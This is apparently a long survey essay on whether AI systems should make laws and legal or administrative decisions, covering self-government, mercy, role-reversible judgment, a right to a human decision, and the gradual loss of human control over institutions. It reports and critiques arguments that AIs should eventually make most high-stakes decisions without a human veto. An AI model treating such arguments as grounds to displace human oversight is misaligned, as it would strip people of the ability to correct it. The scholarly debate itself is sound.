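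*Self-Government* (2025), a handbook chapter, argues that accounts of self-government as rule by the people's will are fatally flawed and proposes a more deflationary account. Joint authorship is arguably a modest account of this kind, since it requires only that some citizens share aims, not that a whole people have a single will. But how many voters have the intentions it requires is an empirical question, and people who vote out of habit or to annoy a relative don't have them.

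### Citizens who can repeal the algorithm

The citizens in the story chose the algorithm. If they can also repeal it, they may seem to remain responsible for whatever it does, just as a person who hires an architect is still responsible for having her house built.

Lovett and Zuehl discuss a similar case, a small society whose elders decide everything but would lose power at once if people stopped supporting them. They think its members are joint authors of being ruled by elders, but not of what the elders decide. Similarly, citizens would be joint authors of having the algorithm make their laws, but not of the law on rent assistance. Lovett and Zuehl add in a footnote that authoring a procedure falls far short of fully authoring one's political affairs.

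But parliaments work in much the same way. Most voters have no view on most clauses, and legislators delegate many details to officials. Lovett and Zuehl reply that voters can still shape policy by choosing representatives who share their views or by removing those who don't. But this reply doesn't depend on the representatives being human. A discussion of AI government from Forethought, a research organisation, includes the idea of an elected "President Claude". If voters chose an AI for its programme and could vote it out for breaking its promises, they would influence its laws the same way they influence a human president's. The theory gives no obvious reason to count only government by the human president as self-government.

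An algorithm could also respond to citizens without elections, by reading their opinions from surveys or social media. Their attitudes would then cause the laws, but perhaps not in the right way. Lovett and Zuehl suggest that if a third party keeps arranging the world to satisfy people's joint intentions, the result may not express those intentions. People whose opinions are merely collected as data also have no plan to act together. But if they deliberately sent the system their views as part of a campaign to change the law, the survey would start to resemble a vote.

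*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) considers AI agents that vote on behalf of individual citizens. It argues that even if the agents followed citizens' preferences faithfully, they would undermine the reasons to value democracy that depend on taking part. They could also prevent citizens from changing one another's minds, and might miss information that comes out only when human opponents argue. A perfect algorithm would not miss this information, which affects the quality of decisions, but it would still undermine the reasons that depend on taking part.

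### Informed authorisation

Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, illustrates the same problem with a more gradual story. Researchers build an AI called Landru that designs policy from data about the whole population. Its proposals are so good that politicians start copying them. When a politician ignores Landru's advice and the results are bad, the outraged public votes in a referendum to defer to Landru automatically.

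Slater thinks the public has given up authorisation. He compares the public to an employer whose assistant orders new furniture without asking. The employer has a complaint even if she would have ordered the same furniture herself. If she had told the assistant to decide such things without her, she would have no complaint, but she might still feel that her part in the decision was missing. The second case is closer to Landru, but it is a less convincing example of something bad, because many employers would be happy not to think about furniture. Slater answers that laws matter to people's lives and perhaps to their identities, while furniture usually doesn't.

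Slater thinks a single referendum isn't enough. Autonomy belongs to a long stretch of a person's or a group's life, so the public has to authorise decisions regularly. It must also know something about what it is authorising, because people can't properly be responsible for decisions whose content and reasons they know nothing about. An AI might therefore be acceptable if it could explain its proposals and then put them to a vote, but not if it couldn't explain them. The explanation needn't be simple enough for everybody, as long as some people can understand it and explain it to the rest. Slater doesn't say how often people must vote or in how much detail, though he implies that voting once every 50 years on whether to keep Landru wouldn't be enough.

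Informed authorisation is a more practical standard than joint authorship because it specifies what a government must do, but it could become a formality. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* argues that legitimate authority depends on people being able to withhold their authorisation, and that nobody may feel qualified to withhold it from an adviser they consider superintelligent. Voters would then approve its proposals without scrutiny, like the overloaded boss in Aghion and Tirole's model. Explanations may not solve this, since the experiments on human oversight found that they can make people trust wrong recommendations more. Voters would do better on questions that are partly about values, since they can prefer a quiet town to a fast road without knowing more than the AI about transport.

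### Collective moral achievement

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, offers a different reason for keeping people in charge. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, don't apply if the ruler is an AI that decides better than any humans, alone or together. But he thinks one objection remains, which is that such a system would not give a people, as distinct from its individual members, an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement.

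Suppose one country ends slavery after decades of petitions, boycotts and votes, and another ends it because its algorithm has produced a new law. The second country's law is just as good and frees its slaves decades sooner, but only the first country's people can be proud of what they did together.

This differs from joint authorship because an achievement has to be good. Citizens who jointly enact a cruel law are its authors, but the law is not a moral achievement. On Donahue's account, then, a people gets no credit for the many decisions it gets wrong. His account also explains why someone might object to rule by a committee of wise humans, and he applies the objection to every form of epistocracy. So, like joint authorship, it supports self-government by a people rather than human decision-making in general.

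An obvious worry is that the opportunity harms other people. The enslaved would have good reason to prefer the algorithm, and it would be grotesque to tell them that their neighbours needed time to become better. Donahue could answer that a people needs only an adequate opportunity, which doesn't require leaving it every injustice to fix. A country might let an algorithm abolish slavery and still leave its citizens to decide how generously to treat refugees. It might even count building a just algorithm as one of its achievements, although that would give later generations little to be proud of. How much AI rule the objection excludes would then depend on how much opportunity is adequate.

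### The instrumentalist answer

Instrumentalists think that a way of making decisions is valuable only for its effects, so if the algorithm has the best effects, the country should adopt it and has nothing to regret. Richard Arneson, a prominent defender of this view, argued in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004) that a vote is a small amount of power over other people. He thinks nobody has a right to such power unless their having it leads to morally better results than the alternatives.

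This is a good reply to the comparison with marriage. A woman who rejects the matchmaker mainly risks her own happiness, but voters who reject the algorithm impose worse laws on people who may have wanted it. Estlund, who isn't an instrumentalist about this, also thinks a claim to share in ruling others is far weaker than a claim to run one's own life.

Instrumentalists can also explain the sense of loss without agreeing with it. Rulers who promised better decisions in exchange for unlimited power have usually delivered neither justice nor competence, so people have learned to dislike the exchange. That dislike makes sense with human rulers, and it could persist in a thought experiment that removes the reason for it. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the intuition is mistaken, because people could have good reasons both to fear dictators and to value authorship of their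 own decisions.

An instrumentalist has to say what counts as a good result, but citizens disagree about justice. Bennett (2017), in *Democracy and its relationship with the market*, defends a version of instrumentalism meant to be impartial between conceptions of justice. It favours political systems that promote the knowledge and moral motivation of decision-makers. It therefore supports democracy only while no other system does better on both counts, and it would support AI lawmakers if they came to have more knowledge and better motives than people.

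Many complaints about AI rule are instrumental, meaning they concern its results, but aren't labelled that way. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes the complaint that rule by experts would worsen inequality or fail to serve the public good from the complaint that it would impose values on people or dominate them. Better software could answer the first complaint, but no improvement in results would answer the second. According to the paper, advocates of democratic approaches aren't always clear about which they mean.

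### Handing decisions to morally reflective AIs

The most direct recent case for giving up human control comes from Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. This is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a personal guest post while a visiting scholar at Forethought. He argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, but only if they meet six conditions:

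- Alignment: there is strong evidence that they have no hidden aims.
- Philosophical aptitude: they look for moral truths and sometimes reach views that people don't hold.
- No lock-in: they stay willing to change their values in response to new evidence.
- Coherence: their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- Intelligence: they are capable enough for the decisions they receive, and immensely superior to people before they receive most of them.
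- Testing: they have already done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and have advised people on high-stakes decisions.

He gives three main reasons. AIs could be more virtuous than people, because their makers can aim at virtue, which evolution didn't do. They could also be much more intelligent, and they could decide fast enough to manage a period of very rapid technological change.

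A fear of moral error underlies these arguments. Past societies accepted slavery, torture and needless wars, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to make no comparable mistake. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that people may be neglecting the suffering of wild animals and may in future mistreat digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers. He doubts that good advice would help much, since people who come to think that eating meat is wrong seldom stop eating it. He guesses that a future run as a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future. He also guesses that the future he expects without a handoff would have less than a tenth of the value of that compromise, which puts the human-run future below 1% of the best one.

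He has several replies to the charge that a handoff would disenfranchise people. Voters already hand power to representatives. Children can't vote, and nobody asks for a public vote on which cancer treatments to develop. If digital minds come to exist in enormous numbers, keeping humans in charge would disenfranchise nearly everyone. Humans could also keep control of the solar system while AIs directed the resources of the rest of the universe. He finds it plausible that democratic participation has only instrumental value, but he thinks the stakes would outweigh participation even if it had value of its own.

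Someone could accept all six conditions and still doubt that anyone could tell when an AI had met them. Bentham's Bulldog proposes asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. But he expects the correct moral view to look bizarre to us, so philosophers might rate an AI that had found it poorly, or approve one that was merely good at arguing. He also says he would generally prefer Claude's decisions to most presidents', if Claude were coherent enough for the job. This has the same weakness, because being pleasant and reasonable in conversation is poor evidence of how a system would use power.

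He argues against a human veto by saying that giving a complete amateur a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve them. This is right about chess, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning, but citizens also decide together what they are trying to achieve. The analogy is stronger if moral truths exist and the AI knows them, but that is a very large assumption to build a constitution on. If there are no such truths, he would have AIs pursue a compromise between the values people would hold after ideal reflection. People who lose out in that compromise could reasonably ask why they had no part in making it.

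Estlund treats superior competence more carefully. Adults may overrule children because they are more competent, and he suggests that a large enough gap in competence might also limit the right to an equal say in politics. But a gap alone probably doesn't justify overruling an individual. The person must also fall below some threshold of competence, since being able to choose better doesn't entitle anyone to take over a competent adult's choices. If the same is true in politics, a superintelligence's existence wouldn't by itself disqualify human voters. Their own decisions would also have to be bad enough. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they are, and his list of past atrocities supports that better than the AIs' intelligence does.

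If digital minds had votes and could have intentions, humans could share intentions with them and jointly author the law. Lovett and Zuehl deny that large numbers dilute authorship, so even a human among a trillion digital citizens could in principle be as much an author of the law as she is now, provided that her side sometimes won. But Bentham's Bulldog wants to hand decisions to AIs partly because they would make decisions that people oppose. Humans would be a permanent minority on those questions, and Lovett and Zuehl think permanent minorities have relatively little self-government.

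Dividing up the universe would avoid much of this conflict. Lovett and Zuehl think it matters more to people to author their own political affairs than somebody else's, and decisions about a distant galaxy would have little effect on daily life on Earth. The division would be less satisfactory for someone who thinks the worst moral errors are happening on Earth.

### How much the loss should count

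The two sides disagree less about what to do than they seem to. Lovett and Zuehl see weighty reasons to adopt a perfect algorithm in a gravely unjust society, and Bentham's Bulldog would adopt one even if people lost something of value. They could agree to hand decisions to the algorithm and disagree only about whether to regret it. But many less than perfect systems would decide only slightly better than people do, and whether to adopt one of these depends heavily on how much people would lose.

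No one has put a figure on the loss of self-government. The numbers in Bentham's Bulldog's essay make any human interest look trivial, but they depend on vast populations of digital minds that can feel. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that these minds could outnumber humans by a quadrillion to one, and warns readers not to take it too literally. If we leave those minds out, a government deciding whether to automate its housing policy has much smaller benefits to weigh against that loss.

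The loss may also be smaller than talk of self-government suggests. Lovett and Zuehl think that apathetic citizens miss out on democratic autonomy, and that ignorant or irrational ones get little of it even when they vote, so a country with many such citizens has less self-government to lose. They are also open to the idea that a morally bad life is worse for being self-authored, in which case the value of self-government might disappear when citizens use their power badly enough. Gravely unjust societies would then have the most to gain from the algorithm and the least to lose.

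These arguments mostly concern laws. Suppose citizens have voted for a rule on who gets help with rent, and software replaces the clerk who applied it. If the software applies the rule exactly as they intended, they have no less authorship than before, and may have more if the clerk used to ignore the rule. The woman who has lost her job may still want a person to decide her case, but her reason would have to be based on her position as the person being judged.

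## What a person gains from being judged by another person

The woman who lost her job might want a person to decide her claim because a person would see that her missing payslip had an innocent explanation, or could tell her why he refused the claim. Better software might do both. She might also want the decision to come from somebody who could lose a job too, and no improvement in software would give her that.

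Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, base their argument on something like this last wish. The usual defence of human judges is that they catch errors machines miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson expect this defence to weaken as technology improves, so they look for a reason to keep human judges that would hold even if machines judged better. Their reason is role-reversibility, the condition that those who judge could themselves be judged in the same way.

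### The juror and the defendant

Their main example is the criminal jury. In steps, the argument is:

1. Citizens of a democracy are equals, so anyone who judges another person should be open to the same kind of judgment.
2. A juror meets this condition. She lives under the same criminal law as the defendant, and in another year she could be the one on trial.
3. A machine doesn't meet it, because nobody can prosecute or imprison a machine.
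4. So some judgments, including a jury's verdict, should stay with humans even if machines would judge better.

Jurors who know that the roles could be reversed may look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of God go I". Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also think that role-reversibility makes a verdict a form of self-rule. They claim that role-reversibility explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons to keep juries, though not that it is why juries arose. It fits the practice of calling ordinary people for one case and then sending them home to live under the law they have just applied. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants.

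The first step requires more than equality between people. As long as nobody controls it, an AI judge gives no citizen power over another, so it meets Estlund's condition of symmetrical subjection as trivially as the deity's algorithm does. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson must therefore also claim that a defendant is wronged if her judge, human or not, stands outside the law. A favourable review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, accepts this claim and stresses that a robot judge can't experience punishment.

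Many human decision-makers don't meet the condition either. An official who decides asylum claims is usually a citizen, so her country can't deport her and she will never be in the applicant's position. Foreigners can stand trial before American juries but can't serve on them. The benefits clerk comes closer to meeting the condition, since she might lose her job one day and need benefits herself. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson ask only that the roles could be inverted in a "meaningful sense", and perhaps it is enough that the asylum official can imagine being a refugee. But then the condition depends on her imagination rather than on any risk she runs, and it is less obvious why it should matter that a machine can't be imprisoned.

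### Ends that a machine might serve

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. Role-reversibility could then be necessary for human judges but not for AI judges.

Having judges who are subject to the law they apply plausibly encourages restraint and impartiality. People who may one day face that law have a reason to apply it carefully, and they can't easily exempt their own group from it. Similarly, when one child cuts a cake and another chooses the first slice, the child cutting has a reason to cut evenly. A machine that always cut evenly wouldn't need the rule. The company or ministry that built an AI judge might have interests of its own, but that problem is about who controls the judge, and making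 the judge liable to prison wouldn't solve it.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) reply to the objection in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*. They still describe role-reversibility as a deontic reason, meaning one of duty that holds whatever the results. But they also argue that it makes mercy easier, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. This accepts a good part of the objection. If role-reversibility matters because it helps to produce mercy, the dispute is about whether a machine could produce mercy in some other way.

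### Whether mercy can be automated

UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* summarises a lecture in which Brennan-Marquez said that justice concerns what people deserve, while mercy is by definition undeserved and legal rules can't fully explain it. *Mercy in Context*, a law review article, discusses a woman convicted of premeditated murder. The law requires a fifty-year sentence, but her lawyer asks for less because she once earned a military medal.

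If a government wrote a rule that takes five years off a sentence for a medal, every decorated murderer could claim the reduction as a right, and it would be part of the sentence that the law requires. This is a good reason to think that a formula can't show mercy, but a much weaker reason to think that no software can. A language model could read about the medal, the murder and the rest of the woman's life, and recommend forty years without needing a rule about medals.

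An old puzzle about mercy also makes it hard to say what the machine lacks. If the medal is a good reason for a shorter sentence, a capable machine could weigh it. If it isn't, a judge moved by it is being arbitrary. One answer is that some reasons permit mercy without requiring it. A creditor may forgive a debt because the debtor is ill, although the debtor has no right to this, and a stranger can't forgive it on the creditor's behalf. Perhaps a judge or jury forgives on behalf of the community, and a machine has no more standing to do so than the stranger. But a bank can authorise software to write off small debts. The debtor then owes nothing, even if it sounds odd to say that the software forgave her. Likewise, if a machine were authorised to shorten the murderer's sentence, she would leave prison ten years early, and she might care about little else.

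Even if mercy requires a human, it doesn't require one who could swap roles with the defendant. Seneca, whom Henderson and Brennan-Marquez invoke, wrote his essay on mercy for the emperor Nero, whom no defendant would ever judge. He described mercy as the leniency of a superior towards an inferior. Presidents who pardon prisoners are in a similar position to Nero. Role-reversibility could still make mercy more common, but that claim would need empirical evidence.

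The reply therefore only partly meets the objection. It identifies something a machine may be unable to give, but it supports keeping a human who can be lenient, whether or not that human could ever be put on trial. It doesn't support having humans decide everything else in the case. Software could calculate the sentence the law requires, and a judge could be allowed to shorten it but not lengthen it. Brennan-Marquez's lecture also claimed less than the reply does, saying that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than consistent or just outcomes.

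*The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) defends a strong role for mercy in court but notes that Kantians and utilitarians have historically been sceptical of it. An obvious worry is that leniency for one prisoner is unfair to another who committed the same crime, particularly if judges are more merciful to people like themselves. The American judges who were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score give this worry some support.

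Mercy is also of little use to the asylum seeker or the woman who needs rent money, because they are asking for what the law already promises them. They may need equity instead, which means adapting a general rule to a case its drafters didn't foresee. Equity gives people what they are due, so software that understood the purpose of a rule might supply it.

### Huq's doubts about the contrast

Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her in error, and the mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) uses this story, which he credits to the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, to ask whether people should have a legal right to a human decision, such as the one in Article 22 of the GDPR. He mainly considers decisions that governments make in large numbers,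 including those on welfare and bail, and concludes that no general justification for such a right succeeds.

He argues in part that human and machine decisions differ less than people assume. Machine learning and a clerk's mind are both hard to see into, and in some ways software is easier to examine. An auditor can change one fact on the woman's form, run the program again and see whether the answer changes, whereas a clerk would remember the first form.

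Huq also points out that people get along without seeing into one another's minds because they are good at guessing what others believe and want. This may weaken his argument, since people learned to make such guesses about other people and may guess badly about software. A claimant who has some idea of what will persuade a clerk, even if she couldn't explain how the clerk thinks, may have no idea which detail of her bank statement will count against her when a model assesses her claim.

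Every machine decision also involves people, who choose the type of model, select the data, label the examples and keep the system running. Because every system already has some human involvement, Huq infers that a right to a human decision must mean a right to have a human use judgment after the software has classified the person. He then asks why the timing should matter, and suspects that the demand is little more than an aesthetic preference.

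This has a better answer than he allows. The engineers who trained the model never considered this woman's payslip. Only someone who comes to the case afterwards can do that, which is why the working test treats adopting a rule and applying it as separate decisions. Timing therefore distinguishes a judgment about her from one about claimants in general. This doesn't yet show that a human has to make the judgment about her.

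### Accuracy, reasons and dignity

The first justification Huq considers for a right to a human decision is accuracy. He thinks machines can often predict better than people, and that such a right might discourage governments from improving the machines. He gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had an effective model for finding defective water pipes but gave it up in 2018 under pressure from the community. The city went back to relying on human choices and found defective pipes at a far lower rate. He also cites research in which the relevant facts explained only about a third of asylum decisions. Some of the rest may reflect facts the researchers couldn't measure, but an asylum seeker who insists on a human judge can't count on getting a careful one.

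A person also has an interest in taking part in decisions about her and in receiving reasons for them. Huq observes that governments often act without having to justify themselves to the people affected, as when police stop people in the street, the US Supreme Court declines to hear appeals, or legislatures pass laws. These examples show that the law doesn't always require reasons, but the state may still owe them to a woman when it refuses her rent money. If it does, software that could explain its decisions might give her better reasons than a hurried clerk would.

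A related complaint is that a machine treats a person as a member of a statistical group. Wisconsin defendant Eric Loomis objected to a sentencing score partly because it relied on data about groups rather than about him. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to use the score, but not as the determining factor in whether an offender could be supervised safely in the community. Judges generalise too, since their experience consists of other people's cases. A defendant can reasonably ask that the decision take account of the facts that make him unusual. In 2016 a judge was much more likely to do this than a score with a fixed list of inputs, but a system that reads the whole file could also do so.

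Dignity is the hardest of these grounds to assess. Huq argues that a machine may respect it better, because a human hearing can be humiliating when a powerful stranger discusses a person's failings in public and may decide against her out of dislike. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese endorses this argument in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, and adds that overloaded human bureaucracies already treat people coldly. Some claimants would probably rather disclose their debts to software than to a clerk who is also a neighbor.

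Tamez and Symons distinguish the dignity that every human has, which others can violate but not reduce, from the dignity of judicial office, which can rise and fall. Replacing judges with software might make courts less dignified without disrespecting anyone who appears in them. The public would bear that loss, so it wouldn't by itself give a defendant grounds for a personal complaint.

The Nation (2026) gives a recent version of the argument from participation, that robot judges can't reproduce the feeling of having your argument heard. This is doubtful as a claim about feelings. In experiments published in 2024, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans, but that people felt less heard once they learned that a reply came from AI. They may have been prejudiced against AI, or they may have wanted somebody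 to have actually listened, and not just the feeling of being heard.

### A right to a better decision

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. A risk score is usually called well calibrated if its probabilities match actual rates, so that about 10% of the claims it scores at 10% contain an error. Huq also wants the right to cover due process, privacy and equality. Coglianese describes the underlying idea as a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. He thinks people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions.

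In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a new country in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. He argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the words of a statute, have to welcome Judge.AI if it reads statutes better than judges do. Judge.AI could also tell people in advance whether a plan was legal. American federal courts won't do this, and for many people advance answers would be worth more than a sympathetic judge afterwards.

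A better system can still be wrong about a particular person, which is the difficulty with a right to a better decision. Suppose clerks decide 5,000 of 100,000 claims wrongly and software decides only 1,000 wrongly. Before anyone applies, each claimant should prefer the software. But a clerk might have decided some of those 1,000 claims correctly, and Taylor's case may have been like this. Telling these claimants that the system is well calibrated doesn't help them. They need a way to get their own cases corrected, though software could still make the first decision. Huq's inclusion of due process may cover this need, but then a "better" decision requires more than accuracy.

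His proposal would also keep machines out of decisions that require moral judgment and those where there is nothing suitable to predict. These limits matter more now than in 2020, when he could treat moral judgment as something machines plainly couldn't do. Language models can now write a competent argument on either side of most moral questions, so someone who wants to exclude them needs a reason of principle.

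*Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2025) offers part of such a reason, but it also weakens the case for human judges. Hercules is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's imaginary judge with superhuman abilities. Real judges often face normative uncertainty, meaning that they know the facts but aren't sure what is right. Suppose an asylum judge thinks it 70% likely that the law, properly understood, excludes an applicant, and 30% likely that it protects him. If a wrong refusal could cost him his life, she might rationally grant asylum. But she could hardly write in her decision that he may stay even though he probably doesn't qualify. Cox argues that judges who respond rationally to such uncertainty will struggle to give the kind of explanation critics demand of machines, so a right to an explanation doesn't favour humans.

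Cox then raises the same problem as an objection to automated decisions. The standard way of automating a decision requires somebody to settle in advance many questions that ought to stay open, and people who are unsure what a good decision is can't be sure that a machine makes better ones. A language model could perhaps weigh the two readings of the law as the judge does. But to show that the model decides asylum claims better than she does, an agency would need a list of correct answers, and whoever wrote the list would have had to choose a reading. This objection is strongest for contested questions and has little force if the issue is whether a claimant earned 200 or 300 euros last month.

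Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, is blunter than Huq or Cox. He examines the motivations for the right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to foster human agency instead, with people involved before, after and above the loop. Presumably, they would help set up a system, contest its results and supervise it as a whole. Green's evidence on human oversight makes the right's failure easy to believe. But if the right fails because institutions satisfy it with a clerk who rubber-stamps 200 files, that doesn't show that people gain nothing from a clerk who reads them. Adams-Prassl's alternatives might protect the claimant better than the rubber stamp, but the original decision about her would still be automated by the working test.

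### Deciding for the right reasons

Ebrahimi Afrouzi rejects the argument from role-reversibility but still opposes AI judges. In a later article, *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), he imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts, word for word, what a human judge would have written, using only statistical patterns in other texts. Suppose it rules that Tom should pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the monster's only true answer is that certain words tend to follow others. That explains the output but gives Tom no reason to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks that judges in any desirable legal system must reach the right result for the right reasons, and that AI can't do so because it too works by correlation.

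Since the monster's ruling matches the judge's word for word, Tom would receive her reasons too, and could challenge any that were bad. But nobody would have reached the decision because of those reasons. That matters if he wants the court to change its decision, because refuting a stated reason is useless if the result never depended on it. The same is true, though, of a human judge who decides on a hunch, or because she is hungry, and finds reasons later.

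Ebrahimi Afrouzi stipulates that the monster can only match patterns, and it is harder to say whether real AI systems are like it. He also imagines a Martian who predicts rulings from the movements of particles. A human judge's brain consists of particles too, but nobody concludes from this that she has no reasons. Likewise, describing an AI system in terms of statistics doesn't prove that it has none. One could partly test whether it does by removing a fact that its stated reasons rely on and seeing whether the decision changes. Paar (2026) also thinks the obstacle is structural, and argues that refining AI won't overcome it and that accepting AI judges would mean radically rethinking what the judiciary is for in a democracy.

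### What an accurate machine that explained itself would lack

Suppose a machine decided cases more accurately than any human and its explanations were true. Accuracy, opacity and the need to receive reasons would no longer be grounds for preferring a human. The complaint about treating people as statistics would also disappear if the machine considered everything relevant in the file. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument would survive only if the true explanation were a list of correlations. If the machine decided as it did because the payslip proved the claim, the woman would have the kind of reason he thinks she is owed.

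Dignity would still be a reason for human judgment for some people but not for others, which supports letting people choose whether a person judges them. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights similarly proposed letting people choose a human alternative where appropriate. Cox's point would also still hold, but mainly as a reason not to let one system settle questions on which thoughtful people disagree.

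The argument from role-reversibility would hold even if machines made no mistakes. Its strength depends on whether one accepts that a judge must live under the law it applies, and it is most persuasive for juries, because jurors could themselves end up on trial. Mercy would also remain a reason to involve a human in punishment, at least for those who think only a member of the community can forgive on its behalf. Neither argument gives the woman much reason to insist that a person process her rent claim if the rule is clear and the machine applies it correctly.

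## Keeping the ability to correct and take back decisions

When software correctly applies a clear rule to a claimant, she has little to complain about, and an instrumentalist has even less. But an instrumentalist should also care about what happens when the software starts making mistakes.

Suppose ten benefits offices each decide 100,000 claims a year. Clerks get 5% wrong and software gets 1% wrong, so each office that automates prevents 4,000 mistakes a year. Then parliament changes the rules, and the software misapplies the new ones and gets 30% of claims wrong. As long as some offices still have clerks, they can notice that their results differ from the software's and work out which are right. The manager of the tenth office has the same good reason to automate as the first, but once that office automates, no clerks are left to make the comparison.

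If all ten offices had automated and somebody fixed the fault after a month, the software would make about 34,000 mistakes that year, fewer than the clerks' usual 50,000. If nobody fixed it all year, the software would make 300,000. The offices would do better to keep their clerks if faults lasted all year in more than about one year in seven. These figures are invented, but they show that the benefit of automating depends heavily on how fast people can correct the software. No single office has much reason to consider that speed.

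Boudreaux made the same point to RAND. He said that each decision to delegate might make perfect sense, but thousands or millions of them could leave no human really deciding anything. He thinks the change might even feel like a relief.

Kulveit and colleagues develop this into a theory of how people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. People influence institutions explicitly through votes and purchases, and implicitly because institutions need their work and thought. The implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Kulveit and colleagues think its loss could be permanent and could even lead to human extinction. An instrumentalist can accept a much weaker claim, that handing many decisions to AI makes later mistakes harder to correct. This could happen in three main ways: people lose skills, institutions lose staff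 and procedures, and governments and firms lose their reasons to listen to people.

### Skills that people stop using

The best-known evidence on lost skill is the Polish colonoscopy study from *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, in which doctors' unaided detection of precancerous growths fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) after their clinics introduced AI. According to Zhou's review of the study, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), the 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience and did 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived and 648 in the three months after.

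The later group of patients included more men, but that can't explain the fall, because men are more likely to have these growths. A change in how long doctors spent looking might explain it, and Zhou notes that the study didn't report this. It is also unclear whether the fall harmed patients, since the doctors found about as many advanced growths as before.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

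| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations and the Norwegians had stopped. This is encouraging for an office that turns its software off, since it is in the same position as the Norwegians. But the experienced Norwegians were working without AI again about a year after they joined the trial, and they had kept doing colonoscopies throughout, steering the instrument while the AI pointed out polyps. A clerk in a fully automated office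 might go ten years without deciding a claim.

These results are weak evidence about public offices. Finding a polyp requires fast visual attention, whereas a clerk has to know the rules, ask the right questions and judge whether an explanation is true. Even within medicine, AI's effects can vary by task. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that AI improved detection in randomised trials, but that access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' scores in the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis he found. He treats the Polish result as an early signal because it comes from a single before-and-after comparison.

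Comparable measurements of clerks or tax officials are hard to find. An office could produce its own by each year having clerks decide a few hundred old claims without help and comparing their answers with an experienced panel's.

### Offices without the people to resume

Even if clerks recover their skills quickly, an office that wants to take back decisions must still have clerks. Kulveit and colleagues warn of "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take over the work. A college might close its course for benefits advisers years before any office automates. Boudreaux adds that removing AI from many connected institutions would be costly and complicated. For example, the payments department may have rebuilt its systems to accept only the software's output.

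In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS, which could decide that a claimant had committed fraud and demand repayment with heavy penalties, without any employee reviewing the case. The agency reportedly cut about a third of its staff around that time. In 2015 it had to bring people back into these decisions. When the state later reviewed about 22,000 of the automated decisions, it found that 93% were wrong. Many people had already lost wages or tax refunds, and the state didn't agree to a $20 million settlement until 2022.

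Michigan was able to resume after about two years, when many people who knew the old procedures were presumably still around. We can't tell from this what would happen after twenty years, or whether the agency would have acted sooner with its old staff. People who can take decisions back may also do so unwisely, as Flint did when it returned to human choices about its water pipes.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that recovery can become practically impossible. In what Sahoo calls a "capacity cascade", repeated crises use up an institution's money and its best analysts until rebuilding its expertise costs more than it is willing to pay. In his simulation, institutions reach this point in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if people have ways to contest decisions. The mechanism is plausible, since organisations do neglect training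 in a crisis. But these figures aren't forecasts, because they follow from equations and assumptions that Sahoo chose rather than from observations of any institution.

### Governments that need people less

Trained clerks are of little use if a government has no reason to care about its mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have cared partly because they needed people. A government funded by income tax benefits from an educated and productive population, and one that relies on human soldiers and police has to worry that they might refuse its orders. If AI did most of the work and the policing, a government would lose much less by neglecting its citizens.

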